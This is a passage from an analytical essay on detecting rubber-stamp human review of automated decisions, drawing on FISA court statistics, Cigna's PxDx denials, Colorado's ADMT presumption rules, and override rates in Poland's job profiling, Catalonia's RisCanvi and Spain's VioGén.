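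For any such tool, an auditor could time how long it takes to accept a recommendation and how long it takes to override one. If overrides become rarer as the queue lengthens, the extra work of overriding may be discouraging them, though tired caseworkers would produce the same pattern. A better test would be for the office to drop the override form in randomly chosen weeks, see whether overrides increase, and then check whether the extra ones are right.

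### Selection before review

An agreement rate covers only the cases that reach the reviewer. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 claims are simple and the program gets 0.5% of them wrong, while the other 100 are complicated and it gets 20% of those wrong. Caseworkers catch 80% of all errors and never override a correct recommendation. If they review every claim, they agree with the program 98.0% of the time. If the office sends the complicated claims to a specialist team, the caseworkers' agreement rate on the remaining claims is 99.6%, although neither they nor the program has changed.

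Small technical choices can determine which cases reach a reviewer. In all eight of Yorke's set-ups, an answer went to a hypothetical human reviewer if the model's score for it fell below 0.99. This rule flagged 0.9% of answers in one set-up and 41.0% in another. The experiment had no actual reviewers, but agreement rates would probably have differed between such different queues. IPIC raises a related problem, because if its rules wrongly leave a case out, staff have no recommendation to reject and the mistake cannot appear as a disagreement.

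Reviewers can also correct an output before they record a decision on it. A caseworker may spot a misread payslip, enter the right figure, rerun the program and accept the new recommendation. If the log keeps only the last run, it records the correction as an agreement.

In a long-running dispute over the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, critics took its approval rate of over 99% as a sign that it was a rubber stamp. The court's judges review applications for secret surveillance written by government lawyers, so this example involves people reviewing other people's work. Walton (2013), the presiding judge at the time, answered the Senate Judiciary Committee's questions about the approval rate and explained what happens before a ruling.

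The government normally has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff examines the draft, often phones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer passes on to the government. The government can then amend the application, ask for a hearing, submit it unchanged or drop it. The 99% figure counted only final applications. When the court began keeping its own statistics, it found that 24.4% of matters submitted between July and September 2013 had changed substantively because of its questions or actions. Some of these changes affected the information the government provided, and others affected the powers the court granted.

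Both the court's defenders and its critics could cite the new figure. Brenner (2013), in *The Data on FISA Warrants*, wrote that the court "bounces a quarter" of applications, but this overstates the figure because Walton was counting changes, not refusals. Texas Public Radio (2013) reported the figure as the court's defence against the charge of rubber-stamping, but added that critics could also accuse the court of working too closely with the government's lawyers, whom its staff sometimes met two or three times a week. CIO quoted the law professor Stephen Vladeck, who called the data "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court was pushing back on.

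Vladeck had a point, because a count of changes doesn't distinguish a shorter authorisation from a major rewrite. Walton also conceded that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. But judges and staff who read nothing could hardly have prompted changes in nearly a quarter of matters. That figure is decent evidence of attention, which the 99% could never have been, though it doesn't show how many bad applications got through.

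A 2015 law requires a fuller count, published each year in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The Department of Justice (2026) reported both counts for 2025. The court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance and modified the orders in eight of them, or about 3%. The fuller count starts from the drafts and includes applications for physical searches alone, which brings the total to 257. The court granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, and denied 15 in part and 3 in full, so it changed or refused about 39% of the government's initial requests.

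Even the fuller count leaves out some corrections. In the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts report for 2024, a draft that the government abandons after a warning from the court counts as a denial. But an application still counts as granted without modification if the government adds facts to it because of a judge's questions and the proposed order stays the same. Some of the 157 may therefore have changed as well.

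The court can also share the government's errors. Walton (2013) explained in the *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that the law requires the court to hear these applications without an opposing party. If the government's lawyers leave out an important fact, even a diligent judge may have no way of finding it. The court can now appoint outside advisers, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments in 2024, a year with 352 applications. The law provides for these advisers mainly when a case raises a new legal question or concerns certain surveillance programmes, so they are unlikely to check the facts behind most applications.

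For automated outputs, the equivalent of the fuller count is a record of every output's first version, including outputs that someone later withdraws or sends elsewhere. An auditor can then compare the final decisions with the system's original proposals.

### Deliberate deference

Some reviewers approve nearly everything because they have reasonably concluded that the system is better at the task than they are. Suppose the system is wrong on 1% of claims and a caseworker working alone is wrong on 5%. If their mistakes are independent and each claim has only two possible answers, they will disagree on 5.9% of claims, and the system will be right in about 84% of those disagreements. A caseworker who always kept their own answer would make five times as many mistakes as one who always accepted the system's.

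This argument supports deferring to the program when the caseworker knows nothing special about the claim. It doesn't apply when the caseworker can see that the program has used another person's payslip, because that direct evidence outweighs the program's average record. The average may also hide weak spots, since a program that is wrong on 1% of all claims could be wrong on a third of claims from self-employed people if such claims are rare. To have good reason to defer, a caseworker needs to know how well the current version does on the kind of claim at hand.

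Caseworkers who always defer to the program and caseworkers who never look at the claims will both approve every output. Recording caseworkers' own provisional answers would distinguish the two, because the record of a deferring caseworker would include initial disagreements with the program. Another test would be to tell caseworkers that the program has started to make mistakes on one type of claim. Those who were deferring for good reasons should begin to check those claims and override the program's mistakes, while those who never look will keep approving everything.

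### Which of these are rubber-stamping

Approval can still depend on whether the output is right when outputs are selected before review, so such selection does not amount to rubber-stamping. A judge who has a draft corrected before approving it may well have refused the original, and a caseworker whose cases are easy may still be ready to object.

Reviewers can end up rubber-stamping when disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. A caseworker who recognises that a refusal is wrong but approves it to avoid filling in a form would have approved a correct refusal too. This fully meets the definition of rubber-stamping even though the caseworker was paying attention, and most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the form.

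Anchoring meets the definition only for some errors. In the income example, where the program estimates £1,100, the caseworker accepts a refusal if their own figure would have been between £900 and £1,000, but still objects if it would have been lower.

Shared errors and mistakes a program learns from its own reviewers are more debatable cases of rubber-stamping. The definition literally covers both, since the caseworkers would approve that particular mistake every time. But they reached the answer by their own reasoning and would have objected to an error they could see. It seems fairer to call this a failure of the review process than rubber-stamping by the reviewer, because more attentive caseworkers using the same file would not fix it.

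People will probably disagree most about deliberate deference. A caseworker who always defers to the program fits the definition of rubber-stamping exactly, but the approval still depends on evidence of the program's record and would stop if that record got worse. That may be enough to justify deferring in an office that only wants to minimise wrong decisions, but not in one that has told claimants a person will check their case.

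## Procedural tests: time, information and authority

An organisation accused of rubber-stamping usually answers by describing its procedure. In the benefits office, the manager might point out that caseworkers can open every claimant's file, took a two-week course, aren't hurried and may change any recommendation they disagree with. An outsider can check most of this without having to find out whether any recommendation was right. This makes procedural tests easy to apply, which is probably one reason regulators like them.

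Procedural tests can rule out real review, at least for some errors, by showing that the reviewer lacked information, time, authority or competence. If the reviewer had all four, the tests show only that real review was possible. For example, a caseworker who cannot see a payslip cannot notice that the program misread it, so if the office's software hides payslips, the office's review will not catch that kind of error. If the software displays them, the caseworker may or may not read them.

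Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 of 100 offices review properly and all 40 meet the four conditions. Suppose 45 of the other 60 also meet them, since it isn't hard to give people a file and a job description. An office that passes then has a 47% chance of reviewing properly (40 out of 85), only slightly above the original 40%, while an office that fails has no chance. In practice, failing rarely rules out proper review completely, but passing should still be weaker evidence than failing wherever a careless office can pass without much effort.

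### Time

A time test compares how long reviewers spend on a case with how long a real check would take. Auditors usually calculate the time spent from timestamps for when the reviewer opened the case and when they made the decision. Without timestamps, an auditor can divide the hours worked by the number of cases.

The average review time limits how many cases can have been properly checked. If a proper check takes at least m minutes and reviewers average t minutes per case, at most a fraction t/m of the cases can have had one. Suppose a proper check requires adding up the payslips, which takes at least 4 minutes, and caseworkers average 30 seconds per claim. At most one claim in eight had a proper check, however the caseworkers divided their time. Their catch rate could still be higher than one in eight, because they might recognise suspicious claims at a glance and spend their time on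 those.

The best-known figure of this kind comes from a March 2023 report by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, on a system called PxDx at the US health insurer Cigna. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50.

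At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If looking at one patient's records takes even a minute, 100 hours is enough for 6,000 claims, or 2% of the total. Even if the average time were ten times longer, four-fifths of the claims would not have had a one-minute look. This is about as strong as procedural evidence against individual medical review gets. The people signing were doctors employed to make such decisions, so an audit of their qualifications and job titles would have found no problem.

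Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple way to check codes on common, low-cost procedures and that it speeds up payment to doctors. It added that the check doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and that doctors can resubmit a claim or appeal. This reply has some force in part, because if the task is only to compare two codes with a list, a person has little to add and a short review does no harm. But the doctor's signature then adds little either. A patient whose claim Cigna refuses after treatment may also still have to pay the bill.

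Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The patients relied on plan wording that said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna had broken that promise by leaving the decision to an algorithm. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the alleged facts as true, so the decision did not establish how long the doctors spent or what they looked at.

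A short review time does not prove rubber-stamping. Some checks take only a second, such as seeing whether a form has a signature. A caseworker may have read a paper file before opening the claim on the screen, in which case the timestamps leave out most of the review. A supervisor may spend an hour confirming that a new rule applies to a group of 200 identical claims and then approve them all within a minute. The log would show 0.3 seconds per claim. Including the preparation raises that to about 18 seconds, which may be plenty if the only open question was the same for all 200. An auditor therefore has to work out what the reviewer needed to find out, and where they could find it, before choosing a minimum time.

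Average review times can also hide very different habits. A caseworker who spends 5 seconds on each of 950 claims and 10 minutes on each of another 50 averages about 35 seconds per claim, the same as one who spends 35 seconds on every claim. If a proper check takes 4 minutes, the first has checked 50 claims and the second none. The first caseworker is doing some review, but how well they do the job depends on how well they choose the 50.

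Long review times are weaker evidence of careful review than short ones are of rubber-stamping, because long times are easy to produce without reviewing anything. Most timers record how long a window stayed open, so a reviewer can open ten claims, go to lunch, and have ten long reviews on record. If the office greys out the approve button for the first 60 seconds, a reviewer who was going to click through can wait.

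Padded review times leave traces. If a reviewer keeps ten windows open for an eight-hour shift, the system logs 80 hours, which an auditor can compare with the hours on the payroll. If the office imposes a 60-second minimum and most approvals arrive at 61 or 62 seconds, reviewers are probably waiting for the approve button to become active. A caseworker who reads the evidence will normally need longer for a self-employed claimant with a year of invoices than for someone with a single payslip, so similar times across easy and hard claims are suspicious. Longer times on harder claims are mildly reassuring, though they could also come from someone scrolling to the end of a longer file.

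### Information

The information test covers what the reviewer could see when deciding and whether any of it came from outside the system under review. The office can document this with screenshots of the review interface, lists of access permissions and logs of the documents each reviewer opened.

Reviewers who lack a piece of information cannot detect the errors that only it would reveal, but they can still detect others. Suppose a caseworker sees a name, a monthly income of £1,100 and a recommendation to refuse, with no payslips. The caseworker cannot discover that the true income was £940. They could still object if the screen showed a cleaner earning £90,000 a month. An auditor who says that reviewers lacked information should therefore name the errors they could not detect without it.

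A caseworker with access to the payslips can discover the £940, but still has to open the file, add up the figures and trust that total over the program's. The file may also be wrong, as with the duplicate pay records.

How the evidence is presented also matters. In the University of Kent's example, an AI summary leaves out the crucial sentence. An omission like this can decide a case even if the summary contains no recommendation that a reviewer could reject. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a new law on automated decisions, leaves a gap here because it excludes tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The exclusion is understandable, since few people would want a legal notice for every piece of sorting software.

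Reviewers may also need to know how the system reached its output. In its August 2026 draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, the Colorado Department of Law said that developers should, where appropriate, include instructions for determining the reasoning and main factors behind an output. This could help a good deal, since a caseworker who sees that the £1,100 came from two payslips with the same date has a fair chance of spotting a duplicate. But an explanation can also make a wrong refusal more convincing, so providing one doesn't guarantee better review.

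A record of what a reviewer did with the information is better evidence than a record of access. In a comment filed in Colorado and summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, graduate student Kerry Thornhill proposed keeping records of what human reviewers actually considered. An access log might show that a caseworker opened the payslips at 10:42. A note that the payslips total £940 is much harder to produce without adding them up, and an auditor can check the sum. The note is worth more if the caseworker wrote it before seeing the recommendation, since a note written afterwards may only justify accepting the recommendation.

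### Authority

A reviewer has authority if they can change the result. The software's permissions are more reliable evidence of this than job descriptions or written delegations of power. A caseworker whose screen offers only "confirm" and "view details" cannot change the result, even if their job description gives them that authority.

Most failures of authority are not obvious. A caseworker may need a supervisor's consent to reject a recommendation, and the supervisor may nearly always refuse. Suppose caseworkers ask to change 60 of every 1,000 recommendations and supervisors allow 14. If the log keeps only final decisions, it shows an agreement rate of 98.6%, and the 46 refused requests look like agreement. The caseworkers are paying attention but lack the authority to act on most of their objections. To test whether caseworkers have real authority, an auditor should look for refused requests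 and check what happened to the people who made them. Caseworkers have little real authority if their overrides lead to bad performance reviews.

Authority can also be too narrow. Some reviewers can refer a claim to someone else but cannot approve payment themselves. Referral can be enough if the next person makes a fresh decision, but it does little if it goes to a colleague with the same recommendation and the same long queue.

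Authority is the one procedural condition that a single override can establish. If a caseworker changed a refusal, the office paid the claim and nobody reversed the decision, then caseworkers had the power to change at least that sort of result. A lack of overrides doesn't show that they lacked this power, because they may have had no occasion to use it.

### Competence

Competence is the ability to recognise that an output is wrong. It requires knowledge of the subject and some knowledge of the system, such as which kinds of claim it tends to get wrong. Offices usually document competence with qualifications and training records, which are informative when they are missing. Someone who has never learned the savings rules would notice only by luck that the program misapplied them, although they might still catch an arithmetic error.

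A training certificate is much weaker evidence of competence. It shows that someone finished a course, perhaps before the rules last changed, and a person may be good at catching one kind of error and bad at catching another. A test with known answers would be better, but a caseworker who does well with ten claims in a quiet room may do worse with 200 on a Friday afternoon. Caseworkers who were once good at the calculations may also lose the skill after the program has done them for three years, and their training records would not show the decline.

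If the reporting is right, Cigna's doctors had the medical knowledge for a real review but no time to use it. An untrained reviewer with plenty of time is no better. Failing any one of the four conditions can be enough to make a review inadequate, so an organisation gains little by averaging them into a score. A compliance checklist that gave Cigna three points out of four would hide how much the reported lack of time mattered.

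Passing all four tests would not rule out rubber-stamping either, because a caseworker can pass them and still always trust the program over their own judgement, or be anchored on its estimates. Office B's caseworkers could have half an hour per claim, complete files, full authority and law degrees, and still miss nine errors in ten.

### Token involvement in European and British law

Lawmakers have mostly relied on procedural conditions to distinguish decisions made by a person from those made by a machine with only nominal human involvement. The EU guidelines on automated decisions, which European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, require oversight to be meaningful and not a "token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. That passage covers three of the four conditions but does not mention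 time. The data requirement still implies some minimum time, since a reviewer could hardly consider all the relevant data in 1.2 seconds.

California's rules on automated decisions, which also apply from 1 January 2027, are similar. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their three-part test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. This is stricter than a list of conditions because the analysis must actually take place. A company would need more than a list of permissions to prove that the reviewer did it.

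Two courts in Amsterdam reached opposite conclusions about the same Uber procedure. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decision. Uber answered that a specialist risk team had looked at the cases and that two members had to agree. In 2021 the district court accepted this as human involvement. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, and treated the human role as little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding.

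Uber's two-person rule described a demanding process, but the appeal depended on whether the company could show that the two people had done anything of substance in these particular cases. The judges did not establish how the employees would have reacted to a false accusation of fraud. They didn't need to, because Uber had to prove its own defence and had too little evidence. Uber's failure to prove that the reviews were real does not show that the employees never read the files. But a company that conducts real reviews can usually keep some record of them, whereas a driver cannot find out what happened in a distant office.

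In a companion judgment on the same day, the court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to give its drivers more information about automated processing, including the scores it used to estimate the probability of fraud. A person can make the final decision and still let such a score determine it, an issue that the EU's highest court addressed in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote a similar distinction into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act also relaxed the restrictions on solely automated decisions, so for most of them the classification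 now determines whether people get safeguards, such as a chance to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The ICO published draft guidance on the new provisions in 2026.

Its findings on recruitment suggest where that test will be difficult to apply. The hiring managers had the authority to choose anyone, could have opened every application and presumably knew what the job required. Under those conditions, they may well have made real decisions about the applicants near the top of the list, but they tended to ignore those with lower scores. So a procedural test has to cover each group of decisions, and in hiring the rejections deserve the most attention, because they are numerous and nobody at the company bears the consequences.

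In its earlier guidance on AI and data protection, the ICO said that decisions may effectively be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system's outputs and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed them. Both conditions are necessary, because a test based on routine agreement alone would wrongly count the careful caseworkers in Office A as rubber-stamping. If there is also no evidence of assessment, a regulator has reasonable grounds for suspicion, which the organisation can answer by producing such evidence. But that evidence will usually be procedural, so a well-organised Office B could produce it too.

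### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, addresses this question of proof in more detail. It applies when an organisation using such technology (a *deployer*) lets it "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person, for example on a job, a loan or a home. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The duties that follow do not apply if the tool has no material influence, so deployers have good reason to argue that their staff decide for themselves.

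Whether an output affected an outcome depends on what the decider would have done without it. The Attorney General's office, which had to write the detailed rules, turned this into something a company could document, starting with a presumption. Ogletree (2026), a law firm's summary of the August draft, describes two versions of it. Both presumed material influence when the output concerned the individual, either the decider reviewed it or it screened information for them, and it was consistent with the outcome.

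The versions differed in what would rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, a deployer could show that the decider recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, never saw it, or decided against it. It could also show that other documented and consistently applied factors had determined the decision. Under Standard 2, the deployer had to show that someone had independently reviewed substantial other information consistent with the outcome, and had the authority and understanding to act on it. Standard 2 also set a higher threshold for influence, since an output could count as trivial if independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

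Lenders preferred Standard 2. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026) objected that Standard 1 would treat nearly every model output in a credit decision as material, even where other factors had driven the result. That is a fair objection to the threshold, but Standard 1 would provide better evidence. A judgement recorded before the decider sees the output comes close to showing what they would have decided in that case without it, which an independent review of other information can't do if the score is already in view.

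The office chose Standard 2 for its October draft and adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiter's newsletter that quotes the adopted text, reports that the state now presumes a tool's output mattered to a decision when the output is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process".

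To rebut this, the deployer needs evidence about the person who decided. The adopted list covers all four procedural conditions: the decider independently reviewed or analyzed "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is automated decision-making technology), and had the reasonably necessary time, the authority and the expertise to do so. Time is an addition, since neither list in Ogletree's summary of the August draft included it. The rules set no number of minutes, which seems right because the time needed varies so much from case to case. A deployer will therefore have to explain why the time it gave people was enough.

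Staney describes an official example in which a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score during the decision, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips as writing, "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal." If the manager had simply hired the top name on a ranked list, there would be no evidence of a review to offer.

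In this example, the rebuttal could also succeed when it shouldn't. The manager may have done everything on the list and still preferred one of two close candidates because the score was higher. The evidence shows that the manager had other grounds for the decision, but it cannot show that the manager would have chosen the same person without the score. The legal question is whether the score influenced the decision, but the evidence Colorado accepts is mostly about the conditions of the review and the effort put into it. That may be unavoidable in a rule for ordinary employers, since few will run experiments on their hiring managers.

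Staney reports that, as of early December, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and a court order had put enforcement on hold until two weeks after a ruling in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI filed that suit in April against the law's predecessor. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. Companies get 60 days to correct a violation, and the Act gives individuals no new right to sue.

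The presumption helps determine whether a set of duties applies. It doesn't establish discrimination or a bad decision. After an adverse result, the deployer must send an explanation within 30 days that describes the tool's role. The person can request a human review of the decision, which the deployer must complete within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in that review. Excluding AI removes one source of anchoring, although the new reviewer may still know the first decision.

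The August draft left little doubt that human sign-off would not exempt an employer from these duties. In one of its examples, two people had reviewed the tool's output for a promotion decision, and the employer still had to send a disclosure. In the sample wording, the employer told the employee that it had used an automated system and that two human reviewers had reviewed the decision. A company could follow that example without disclosing whether its reviewers had looked at anything.

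Businesses objected most strongly to the link between agreement and influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce to the October draft, whose trigger still required the output to be consistent with the outcome. The Chamber argued that this "conflates correlation with causation", since the trigger would by design cover a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. It said the trigger would also penalise accurate tools and weaken the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

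The first part of this is correct. Under the October trigger, 986 of every 1,000 decisions in Offices A, B and C would initially be presumed influenced, though the caseworkers in the three offices behave very differently. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the deployer has the files, timestamps and staff to do so, while a rejected applicant has none of these. The claim about incentives is weaker, because a real, documented review rebuts the presumption, so an employer gains from conducting such reviews but not from merely claiming to.

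The Chamber asked for the consistency trigger to be removed. In the adopted text, as Staney quotes it, the presumption applies whenever the reviewer has seen the output. If that quotation is accurate, the change widened the presumption. In the benefits office example, it now covers all 1,000 decisions instead of 986. The Chamber is unlikely to have wanted this, although the new rule is more coherent because agreement was poor evidence of influence to begin with.

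The Chamber also wanted the law to exclude tools that apply fixed cut-offs, on the ground that they exercise no discretion. That might exclude a program like the benefits office's, which applies eligibility rules. The August draft, by contrast, applied the law to a grant programme in which the tool found an applicant's income to be above the limit, even though an employee reviewed the finding. This seems right, because a program with an outdated savings limit refuses people wrongly even though it exercises no discretion.

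Other business objections concerned cost and timing. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked to delay enforcement until 2028 and argued that several provisions went beyond the powers the Act had granted. Crenshaw complained that the Attorney General had offered only a non-binding statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Staney, a recruiter, thinks few hiring teams could prove their reviews today. Employers bought ranking tools to help recruiters review candidates faster, but records of that speed may now count against those employers.

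Consumer groups worried about the opposite problem. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm. The rebuttal list gives some reason for that concern, because a company could draw up a form on which each recruiter ticks that they had enough time, reviewed other information and understood the subject. If the Attorney General accepted such forms, any company with a competent compliance department could rebut the presumption. The presumption's effect will depend largely on whether he insists on evidence from the individual decision, such as interview notes that predate it.

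One item on the adopted list is an outcome rather than a condition. A deployer may offer evidence that it "made a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT output". This is the strongest proof on the list about that particular decision, because a recruiter who hires someone the tool recommended rejecting has not followed the tool. The tool may still have influenced the recruiter, since anchoring can shift a person's estimate without changing the result, but Colorado's law concerns the result.

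An override in one case is poor evidence about any other. Otherwise, an employer could answer a rejected candidate by pointing to someone else for whom it had ignored the score, and could use a single override to defend any number of approvals. Applied case by case, the item would help each of the three offices with only 14 of every 1,000 decisions. Nearly all overrides in Office C are mistakes, so its worst decisions would have the best proof of human independence.

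## Outcome tests: overrides and changed decisions

Outcome tests measure what happened to the decisions, whereas procedural tests measure what reviewers were able to do. Outcome tests are therefore harder to satisfy with paperwork. A caseworker can tick a box to confirm a careful review, but an override changes the claimant's result. Outcome tests are also quick to run, because any office that stores both the recommendation and the final decision can calculate its override rate in minutes.

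The term "outcome test" covers three measurements that take different amounts of work. Calculating the override rate requires only the log. Finding *override accuracy*, the share of overrides that were right, requires rechecking the overridden cases, 14 per 1,000 in the benefits office. Estimating the catch rate requires either checking the 986 approvals for errors as well or planting errors. Public arguments about real systems have mostly relied on the override rate alone.

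### Override rates in three public systems

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, staff interviewed each person at a computer, every entry received a score from 0 to 8, and the total determined the profile. Staff reportedly changed about 0.6% of profiles.

The clerks may have had little power to override the system, even though so few overrides look like rubber-stamping. According to HIIG, the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that profiling replaced assessments by frontline workers, which critics had faulted for leaving too much to the workers' discretion. If the reform was partly meant to limit that discretion, it should have led to a tiny override rate. HIIG also reports that unemployed people tried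 to game the system. Anyone who got a better profile by changing an answer would count in the log as a case of agreement.

The 0.6% also doesn't measure how many profiles were wrong. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, studied the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people, and called for a right of appeal. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* also found that profiling deprived people of that right, so there were no successful appeals that could have indicated the error rate. GISWatch counts the end of the system as a successful human rights intervention.

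Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, self-harm, be violent in prison or break the terms of the sentence. Staff enter up to 43 risk factors, the program calculates a risk level, and a validator, usually a team manager, confirms or changes it. Telos, citing the newspaper La Vanguardia, reports that prison professionals contradicted the algorithm in 3.2% of 89,638 uses. A Catalan official said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' level matched the algorithm's in 95% of cases "if not more".

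The best reason to suspect careless use comes from 20 interviews with prison staff, officials, judges, prosecutors and lawyers in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias* (Alemán Aróstegui, 2023). The prison professionals all complained of too little time, and one interviewee said that people "automate" the work to survive. But these complaints were mainly about completing the assessment. If staff enter the risk factors in a hurry, a validator may find that the result fits the entries and see no reason to override it, so override rates would not reveal the carelessness. Most of the professionals also thought the tool useful, and the sample was not meant to be representative.

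There is some support for the opposite reading, that staff rarely disagree with RisCanvi because it is good. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the tool, describes it as comparable in accuracy to human experts and more lenient. But if experts are stricter when they judge alone, they should want to raise the tool's risk levels fairly often, so a 3.2% override rate hints that seeing the result changes their judgement. The change doesn't necessarily make their judgement worse.

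An error rate would help, and Dribia's audit of RisCanvi, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), provides several. It compared Catalan prisoners' risk levels with what they later did. The full version of the tool failed to rate 72% of violent reoffenders as high risk, and it gave a high-risk rating to 10% of prisoners who did not reoffend violently. If about 5% reoffend, roughly the rate Dribia mentions, about 13% of the ratings turned out wrong. Staff overrode 3.2% of ratings, so they corrected at most a quarter of the wrong ones.

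AlgorithmWatch describes an older official evaluation that counted both medium-risk and high-risk ratings as predictions of reoffending. By that count, the tool correctly classified 77% of reoffenders and 57% of the others, and 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. Those figures imply that about 41% of all ratings were wrong, which would lower the limit on the catch rate to about 8%. Part of the gap between the two evaluations comes from how they counted medium-risk ratings, though they also used different data and versions of the tool.

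Neither limit is fair to the staff, because a risk rating is an estimate of probability. If one in 20 prisoners rated low risk reoffends, "low" may have been the right rating for all 20, and no validator could have known which one to change. For a tool like this, a wrong output should probably mean a rating that a careful assessor with the same file would have rejected, and reoffending figures don't measure that.

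The 3.2% also pools different versions of RisCanvi, since Dribia lists revisions in 2011 and 2017. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of the tool's creators, told Euronews (2024) that it had changed substantially since 2015. The rate also leaves out prisoners who had no current rating to override. A study reported in Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) found that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time.

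Dribia recommended a new model, or at least new cut-off points. Ara reported in February 2025 that the Catalan government would update the algorithm that year. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) still described RisCanvi's results as the main guide for decisions on prisoners' leave and other benefits.

Spain's VioGén system covers women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Police answer a questionnaire, the program rates the risk of another attack, and the rating determines the level of police protection. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reported that the rating stays unchanged 95% of the time, citing a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona. Officials gave about the same figure a decade later in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report.

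Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concluded that officers "are delegating their agency onto the system". It had no access to VioGén's data and acknowledged that its methods could not be conclusive. It also treated 95% of ratings as "95% of police officers", though 95% of ratings would also stay the same if every officer changed one in 20. López-Ossorio, a researcher who helped develop VioGén, told Australia's ABC News that officers with a lot of experience of the tool tend to trust its result. The 95% figure is consistent with both this more favourable explanation and Eticas's.

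The override rate may also understate how often officers disagree. According to Martínez Cristóbal, officers can raise a rating but not lower it. Suppose they think 5% of ratings are too low and another 5% too high. They can change only the first group, so the recorded agreement rate would be 95% even though they disagreed with 10% of the ratings. Martínez Cristóbal calls the low override rate submission to the machine and attributes it to heavy workloads and the extra report an officer must write to justify a change. Both causes are plausible, but they would reduce overrides even among officers who have little trust in the ratings, which is a different problem from blind trust.

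Figures on later violence are alarming but do not provide the missing error rate. The Star reports that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated low reported being harmed again. As with RisCanvi, some harm is expected in any group whose risk is above zero. The ratings also affect outcomes, because a woman gets more protection when an officer raises her rating. If nobody attacks her, the officer may have been wrong to raise it, or the protection may have worked.

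The same report describes a judicial review of 98 killings, in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. To judge the tool by that number, we would need to know what share of all the women it assessed had those ratings. If the share was 80%, women with those ratings were less likely to be killed than the others. That would be some evidence that the ratings carry information, but it would hardly excuse a rule that gave these women too little protection.

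Eticas also argued that the law should require independent audits of such an influential system. The case for audits holds whether officers are careless or careful, because if only 5% of ratings change, the tool largely determines who gets protection and its accuracy matters a great deal. Telos reports that the interior ministry presented a revised system, VioGén 2, after the New York Times investigation. The override rate for that version would need to be measured separately.

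### SCHUFA and lenders who "draw strongly" on a score

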